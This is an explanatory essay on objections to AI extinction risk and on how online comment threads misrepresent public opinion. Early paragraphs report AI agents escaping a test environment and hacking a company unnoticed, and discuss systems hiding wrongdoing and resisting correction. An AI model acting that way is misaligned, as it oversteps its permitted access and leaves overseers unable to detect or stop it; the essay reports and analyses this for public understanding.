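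Much of this argument is about consciousness, the most common topic in Qi and colleagues' sample. But a system doesn't have to be conscious to be dangerous. It matters more whether a text predictor can behave as if it had a goal, and developers now deliberately train models to do so. After a model has learned to predict text, they give it tasks and reinforce the outputs that succeed. They then connect it to other software, which carries out the commands the model writes and returns the results, so the model can try something else if the first attempt fails. Such a system can pursue a goal through many steps whether or not it understands anything.

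OpenAI's agents got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The hack is strong evidence against the claim that these systems can only produce words. It's much weaker evidence that they could threaten human survival, because breaking into a company's computers requires far less than defeating every attempt to stop them.

A more careful version of the objection is that today's methods will never produce AGI. Only 27% of the experts in Field's survey thought that existing methods could. But AI has improved a lot since he published his results in 2025, so some of those experts may have changed their minds. The warnings could also be right even if existing methods aren't enough. Another of the experts said the biggest misconception is that people who warn about catastrophe are "talking exclusively about LLMs" (large language models).

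### "We could just turn it off"

When Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company, was asked in 2016 about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" and added that people would turn the computers off. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice for dealing with a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would have a reason to keep us alive because it would depend on people for its electricity and computer chips. They said it could do without us only in a fully automated economy, and that people would have many chances to stop before creating one.

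Swoboda and colleagues think these arguments underestimate what a superintelligence could do, such as make money on financial markets and persuade people to help it. That is a good reply if the system is that capable, but it doesn't show whether anyone could build such a system, or how quickly. An AI that was only somewhat more intelligent than people might make mistakes and get caught. Schmidt has since become more worried, though mainly about people misusing AI.

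The Hugging Face hack bears directly on Schmidt's question, because OpenAI realised what its agents were doing only after the fact. The company might have been able to switch them off if it had noticed in time. But people can't use an off switch until they know something is wrong, and a more capable system might be better at hiding it.

Pinker's advice is less disputed. Campaigners for a ban on superintelligence also want companies not to build it, but they doubt that competing companies will hold back unless a law makes them.

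### "The probabilities are made up"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Forecasters can base a probability on how often similar events have happened, on a well-tested theory of what causes them, or on their own judgment. AI has never caused an extinction, and nobody has a tested theory of how it would, so forecasters have to rely on judgment. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of dangers from AI, acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating P(doom) and that each estimate is subjective. Field cites estimates ranging from 99%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 1%, by Yann LeCun.

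It's also almost impossible to find out whose judgment is good. A weather forecaster who says there is a 10% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days should see rain on about 100 of them. There is only one human race, so nobody can run the same check on a forecast of extinction. Suppose one person puts the risk at 1% and another at 10%, and humanity survives. The first thought survival 99% likely and the second thought it 90% likely, so survival favours the first by a factor of only

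0.99 / 0.90 = 1.1.

This is a strong argument against treating any particular number as a measurement, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, because "less than 1%" is a personal judgment too. Governments can't avoid the question by refusing to estimate, since a government that does nothing is acting as if the risk is low enough to ignore.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk is negligible. Independent safety standards might qualify, since they could also catch security flaws and ordinary mistakes. A worldwide halt to AI development is much harder to justify this way, because its costs would be very large if the danger did not exist. This objection therefore has more force against drastic measures than against modest ones.

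### "It's an ideology"

Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres argue that both the race to build AGI and the fear of it come from a group of related movements they call TESCREAL. The name stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and say that their followers care more about a utopia in the distant future than about people suffering now.

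The most persuasive part of the argument is about who decides which problems count as important. If the effective altruists who fund research on AI risk mostly support people who already think the danger is serious, agreement among those researchers is weaker evidence of danger than it seems. Funders and researchers can be closely connected. Most of the AI safety researchers in Field's survey came from the fellowship that funded it.

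However, an idea's origins don't show whether it is true. The argument that a very capable system with the wrong goals would resist correction doesn't depend on believing in a future utopia, and neither does most people's worry. Unlike longtermists, most people don't see extinction as uniquely bad, but they can still be afraid of dying.

Some people instead explain talk of extinction psychologically. One speaker in *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, attributed it to men's anxiety about losing status to more intelligent machines. Among the American public, at least, women are as concerned about extinction as men. The speaker may have meant only prominent campaigners, but even being right about their motives would not answer their arguments.

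### Why people who know the technology may be sceptical

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and 111 replied. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. He found two clusters of beliefs, with some experts seeing AI as a tool that people can control and others seeing it as an agent that people may not be able to control. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) found a similar division in news articles, tweets and interviews with people who work in AI, between seeing AI as a passive tool and seeing it as a humanlike "digital mind".

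Many of the experts didn't know the vocabulary of AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the idea that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources. Of the experts, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well. The paper's abstract gives the figure for those who had "heard of" it as only 21%, which doesn't match the detailed results. Of the same experts, 58% were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors.

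Experts who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the other experts. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If that is true of experts, it could easily be true of programmers who comment on forums.

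But the evidence for this is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one answer accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. And people can understand an idea without knowing its name. About half of the experts (51%) agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, even though most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence".

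Field's own experiment also counts against his explanation. He gave each expert one of four short texts: two were about the dangers of advanced AI, one was about dangerous technologies in general, and one was an ordinary news article about AI, included for comparison. Experts' opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not statistically significant. If the experts had been sceptical only because they hadn't heard the argument, the warnings should have had a clearer effect. However, the experiment was small, with only 87 people continuing past this stage, and a short extract can't teach someone a whole field of research.

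People who build AI systems may also be sceptical because of what they see at work. Field cites the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who contrasts an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, with a philosophical one, which starts from imagined, much more advanced systems and works backwards. An engineer who fixes a model's mistakes every day has good evidence that the model is unreliable, but less evidence of what its successors will be like in ten years. Engineers have also seen confident predictions fail. After reading one of the texts, an expert complained that its author had extrapolated "naively" from a graph, and compared this to assuming that transistors could keep shrinking for ever.

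That is a fair criticism of a forecast, but people can make it and still think there is something to worry about. In the survey, 43% of experts agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both. A programmer who calls a warning overblown on a forum may also hold both opinions, but readers will usually see only the first.

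## Do hostile comments reflect what the public thinks?

The comments under a warning about AI are a poor guide to how many people dismiss the danger, because a small share of users writes most of what appears online. National polls are a much better measure of what people believe, but they can overstate how much people care. Nobody seems to have asked forum users the same questions, so it isn't clear how much their views differ from the public's.

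### Who ends up writing the comments

Most Americans don't use the sites where people argue about AI. Gottfried and Park (2025) reported in *Americans' Social Media Use 2025* that 26% of adults used Reddit, up from 18% four years earlier, and 21% used X. Far more used YouTube (84%) and Facebook (71%), and only 4% used Bluesky. These figures include everyone who ever visits a site. In a second Pew survey that year, only 10% of adults used X every day.

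Reddit and X users also differ from the general public. Men are more likely than women to use either site. 15% of men used X daily, compared with 6% of women, so roughly 70% of X's daily American users are men. About four in ten college graduates use Reddit, compared with 15% of people with no education beyond high school. Adults under 30 are far more likely to use Reddit than older people.

These differences probably don't make Reddit's users much more dismissive of the risk of extinction. In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, concern hardly varied by age or sex, but 48% of graduates were unconcerned, compared with 32% of non-graduates. Graduates make up roughly half of Reddit's users and a little over a third of adults. If Reddit's users held the same views as other people with their level of education, about 40% would be unconcerned, compared with 38% of all adults. Reddit's users may also differ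 from other adults in ways that Pew didn't measure, such as how much they like technology.

Only some of a site's users open any particular thread. UC Davis' *Most Twitter users do not follow political elites, researchers suggest* describes a study of more than 1.5 million Twitter users, 60% of whom followed none of over 2,500 American politicians, pundits and news outlets. Some of that 60% will still have seen political arguments, because people can see posts from accounts they don't follow. But a thread about AI and extinction probably attracts people who already have strong feelings about AI, positive or negative.

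Most people who open a thread leave without commenting. This is an example of participation inequality, the tendency for a small share of users to write most of the content on a site. The comments can misrepresent what readers think, because someone who finds a warning ridiculous or infuriating has more reason to reply than someone who finds it mildly worrying.

### How 20% of readers can fill most of a thread

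The figures in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 people open a thread about a warning of extinction, and 200 of them dismiss the danger. Of the dismissive readers, 30% leave a comment, compared with 10% of the rest. If the dismissive share of readers is p and they are k times as likely to comment as everyone else, their share of the comments is

kp / (kp + 1 − p) = (3 × 0.2) / (3 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6 / 1.4 = 43%.

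Reddit readers can vote comments up or down, and comments with better scores usually appear higher. Suppose 40% of the dismissive comments end up near the top, compared with 20% of the others, and moderators then remove a quarter of the dismissive comments near the top for being abusive.

| Stage | Dismissive | Other | Dismissive share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who open the thread | 200 | 800 | 20% |
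| Comments | 60 | 80 | 43% |
| Comments near the top after voting | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| Comments left near the top after moderation | 18 | 16 | 53% |

*Invented figures.*

Someone who reads only the top of this thread would conclude that most people dismiss the danger, when four in five readers don't.

Voting could favour dismissive comments if many of them are jokes, since worried people will also vote for a good joke. Jokes are quick to write, so they can collect votes before anybody has finished a careful reply. But voting would favour neither side if people voted only for comments they agreed with, and dismissive readers were three times as likely as other readers both to comment and to vote. Dismissive readers would then write 43% of the comments and cast 43% of the votes. If people also voted down comments they disagreed with, the 57% of votes cast by other readers would push dismissive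 comments towards the bottom. In a community where most voters are dismissive, worried comments would sink instead.

Moderators can also shift the balance of comments in either direction. Removing abuse makes a thread look friendlier than its users are, while moderators of a community devoted to one side of an argument may remove comments from the other. Claire Robertson, a psychologist who studies how social media distorts people's view of each other, said in GZERO Media's *Social media warped my perception of reality* that moderation is like fighting a hydra, because people who want extreme content move to another site. If she is right, a forum may be calm partly because its angriest users have left.

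We also can't infer how many readers are dismissive from the comments without knowing how each step changed the mix. Suppose 60% of the comments near the top of a thread are dismissive. If dismissive readers were six times as likely as other readers to have a comment there, as in the example before moderation, 20% of readers were dismissive. If both groups were equally likely to have one there, 60% were. If dismissive readers were half as likely, perhaps because they expected other users to attack them, 75% were. Nobody seems to have measured this ratio for threads about AI.

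The example also treats everyone who isn't dismissive as equally unlikely to comment, but terrified people have a strong reason to comment too. Suppose 20% of readers are dismissive, 20% are terrified and 60% are in between, and people in the first two groups are three times as likely to comment as those in the third. Each group then writes a third of the comments. The middle group is the most distorted, falling from 60% of readers to 33% of comments. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 35% of Americans were "somewhat concerned" about a threat to human survival, and people like them may be the most underrepresented in comment sections.

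### How few people write most of the posts

*Inside the funhouse mirror factory* (2024), by Robertson, Kareena del Rosario and Jay Van Bavel, reviews research on how social media distorts people's idea of what is normal. According to Sherwood News' *The online “funhouse mirror” distorting everyone’s reality*, it concludes that a small, vocal minority is responsible. Slashdot's *Are a Few People Ruining the Internet For the Rest of Us?* reports one of its main figures, that 10% of users produce about 97% of political tweets. University of Bath's *The (not so) funhouse mirror factory* (2026) apparently describes the same pattern, but says that 10% of users produce over 90% of political content "online", which is a broader claim than one about Twitter.

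If 10% of users write 97% of the tweets and the other 90% write 3%, the average member of the first group writes

(97 / 10) / (3 / 90) = 291

times as much as the average member of the second. This makes a count of posts a very imprecise measure of opinion, even if the users are a random sample of the public. Take 1,000 users, with the posts spread evenly within each group. Each of the 100 heavy users then writes 0.97% of all posts, and each of the other 900 writes about 0.003%. The standard formula for effective sample size gives

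1 / (100 × 0.0097² + 900 × 0.000033²) = 106.

The posts of 1,000 people therefore carry about as much information as a poll of 106 people. The true figure would be lower because some users post far more than others.

Heavy users also tend to have unusual opinions. Robertson told GZERO Media that the most ideologically extreme people are the most likely to post. In Yang, Young and Vela's *How a small but vocal minority of social media users distort reality*, Van Bavel said that seeing one extreme post after another gives people the wrong idea of what the average person believes. He and his colleagues paid people a few dollars to unfollow some of the most partisan accounts on X. The participants were less hostile to the other party for up to 11 months, and most chose not to follow the accounts again.

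None of this research is about AI. Much of it is about American party politics, where people have known for decades which side they are on. Van Bavel (2026) argued in *Inside the Funhouse Mirror* that political posts are far more extreme than what most people privately believe. If the same is true of AI, posts could overrepresent people who are certain of doom, people who find the idea absurd, or both. The research gives no reason to expect dismissive comments to outnumber the rest.

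### People overestimate how many users are abusive

In *Americans overestimate how many social media users post harmful content*, Lee, Neumann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,090 Americans across three surveys what share of Reddit accounts had posted a severely toxic comment. A comment counted as severely toxic if software predicted that nine in ten people would call it hateful, aggressive and disrespectful. The average guess was a little over 40%. An earlier study of Reddit had found that only 3.1% of active accounts had posted such a comment in 18 months.

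The participants understood what counted as toxic. In the second survey, 185 people sorted 20 real comments into toxic and not toxic, and they mostly agreed with the software. All but eight of them still overestimated the share of accounts that post toxic comments. People who spent more time on Reddit didn't guess any better.

The 3.1% of accounts that posted at least one severely toxic comment in a year and a half wrote 33.3% of all comments on Reddit. That share includes everything they wrote, toxic or not. GZERO Media summed this up as a third of the content coming from accounts that "spew hate", which could be misread as a third of Reddit being hateful. Someone who writes thousands of comments has many more chances to write a severely toxic one, so prolific accounts would be overrepresented in this group even if everybody were equally rude.

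The 3.1% also depends on a strict definition. When Lee and colleagues counted comments that half of people would call severely toxic, 33.1% of accounts had posted at least one, which is much closer to the public's guess.

People also tend to overestimate how outraged the writers of posts are, which makes the whole group seem angrier (Brady, 2023). A programmer who types "doomer nonsense" may be only mildly irritated, but someone who reads 20 such comments may think all the writers are furious.

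In the third survey, Lee and colleagues told some participants the true figure. These participants felt better and saw less moral decline in the country than those who had read about the history of Reddit instead, but they weren't any less cynical about human nature. Learning that few users are abusive seems to correct some of the impression that abuse creates.

### Does the internet make people hostile?

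If being online made ordinary people nastier, a hostile comment about AI might come from someone who would discuss the subject politely in person. Bor and Petersen (2021), in *The Psychology of Online Political Hostility*, tested whether being online has this effect in eight studies with 8,434 participants. They started from the idea that human minds are suited to talking face to face, and that people lose some self-control when they can't see whom they are talking to.

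Khan summarizes the studies for the American Political Science Association in *Does the Internet Make Us Hostile?*. Bor and Petersen surveyed people in the United States and Denmark about how hostile political discussions were online and offline, and how hostile they were themselves. In one experiment, participants read the same political comments and rated how offensive the discussion was. Some were told it had happened online, and others that it had happened offline. Another study asked people how often they saw attacks on themselves, on friends and on strangers in each setting.

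People thought online discussions were more hostile than offline ones, but the same people were hostile in both. Bor and Petersen describe them as status-driven people who are drawn to politics. Reading a message online also didn't lead people to exaggerate its hostility. The best remaining explanation was that online hostility is more visible. Six people might hear an insult over dinner, but thousands can read the same insult on X. Bor and Petersen call their evidence for this explanation "initial".

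They did find a small effect on who takes part. In two of three samples, people who weren't hostile tended to avoid political discussions online, even friendly ones. That would raise the share of comments that are hostile without making anyone more hostile, just as a higher rate of commenting does in the invented example.

Bor and Petersen's results suggest that online abuse of people who warn about AI comes from people who would be abusive offline too. However, the studies were about politics, and they relied largely on what people said about their own behaviour. Few people like to admit that they are hostile. Hostile people may also still take the danger seriously.

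In a follow-up study, *Social media users experience more political hostility in less economically equal and less democratic societies*, Bor, Marie and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15,202 people in 30 countries. Young men were consistently the most hostile group, according to PsyPost's *Social media users tend to face more political hostility in less democratic and more unequal countries*. Men and young adults are more likely to use Reddit, so Reddit users could be ruder in discussions than the country as a whole even if they are just as worried about AI.

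### How polls can mislead in the other direction

A poll can make people seem to care more about extinction than they do, because saying they are very concerned takes seconds and commits them to nothing. In 2023, for example, far more people told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI than told Rethink Priorities they worried a lot in their daily lives about AI.

Writing a comment takes more effort than answering a poll, so it is better evidence that the writer cares about something. But the writer may care more about winning the argument or making strangers laugh than about AI. Comments are also public, so a worried programmer may keep quiet on a forum where "doomer" is an insult, and a sceptic may keep quiet in a community devoted to AI's dangers. Either could tell a pollster the truth in private, though some people give pollsters whatever answer sounds responsible.

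Polls also miss people. Pew's survey of social media use paid people to take part and sent them several reminders, and its response rate was still only 29%. The error this causes before weighting is

error = (1 − response rate) × (respondents' share − non-respondents' share).

If, for illustration, 46% of respondents were worried about AI but only 36% of non-respondents were, the poll would overstate worry by about 7 points (the 10-point gap times 0.71, the share who did not respond). The real gap is probably smaller in a general poll, because most people decide whether to take part before they know that AI will come up. Weighting can also remove some of the error.

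Still, a poll counts each respondent once and can adjust for age, sex and education. In a thread, one person may post 50 times, and people who only read it leave no trace of their views. So polls are better evidence of how many people think AI could end humanity. Threads are more useful for learning which objections people come up with by themselves, which jokes they repeat, and how someone who posts a warning can expect to be treated. A researcher deciding whether to speak publicly might reasonably care more about that treatment than about a national average.

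A mostly dismissive thread and a mostly worried country are easy to reconcile. Quinnipiac found that 25% of Americans were not so concerned or not concerned at all about AI threatening human survival. For a group that size to write 60% of the comments near the top of a thread, each of them would need to be

(0.60 / 0.40) / (0.25 / 0.75) = 4.5

times as likely as other people to have a comment there. That isn't much compared with the 291-fold difference between heavy and light users of Twitter.

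### Asking forum users the pollsters' questions

The best way to find out how forum users differ from the public would be to ask both groups the same questions and compare the forum users' answers with their posts. Bor and Petersen cite a 2019 study by Gregory Eady and colleagues that combined survey answers with Twitter data to see how many people live in political bubbles.

A survey of the general public would contain too few commenters. If 5% of Reddit's users had commented on a thread about AI in the past month (an invented figure), a poll the size of Pew's would include about

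5,022 × 0.26 × 0.05 = 65

of them, which gives a margin of error of 12 points even before weighting. Researchers would need to contact commenters directly as well, by drawing accounts at random from AI threads and paying people to answer. They should draw accounts and not comments, or the heaviest users would dominate the sample again. Some people would refuse, but their comments are public, so researchers could check whether they had been more dismissive than the people who agreed.

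The survey should include YouGov's question on the end of the human race and The Argument's question on voters' top two issues, worded exactly as in the national polls and in a similar order. It should also cover people who read AI threads but never comment, since their views don't appear on the forum. To study moderation, researchers could save comments within minutes after they appear and see which ones moderators later remove. They could also ask users to guess how many others on the forum are worried about extinction, which would show whether the comments mislead daily readers.

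Reddit comments could be more dismissive than the public for any of three reasons. Reddit's users as a whole may be less concerned than other Americans, or the users who choose to comment may be less concerned than those who only read. Commenters may also be as worried as everyone else but still write mostly jokes and insults, in which case their comments would be a bad guide even to their own opinions.
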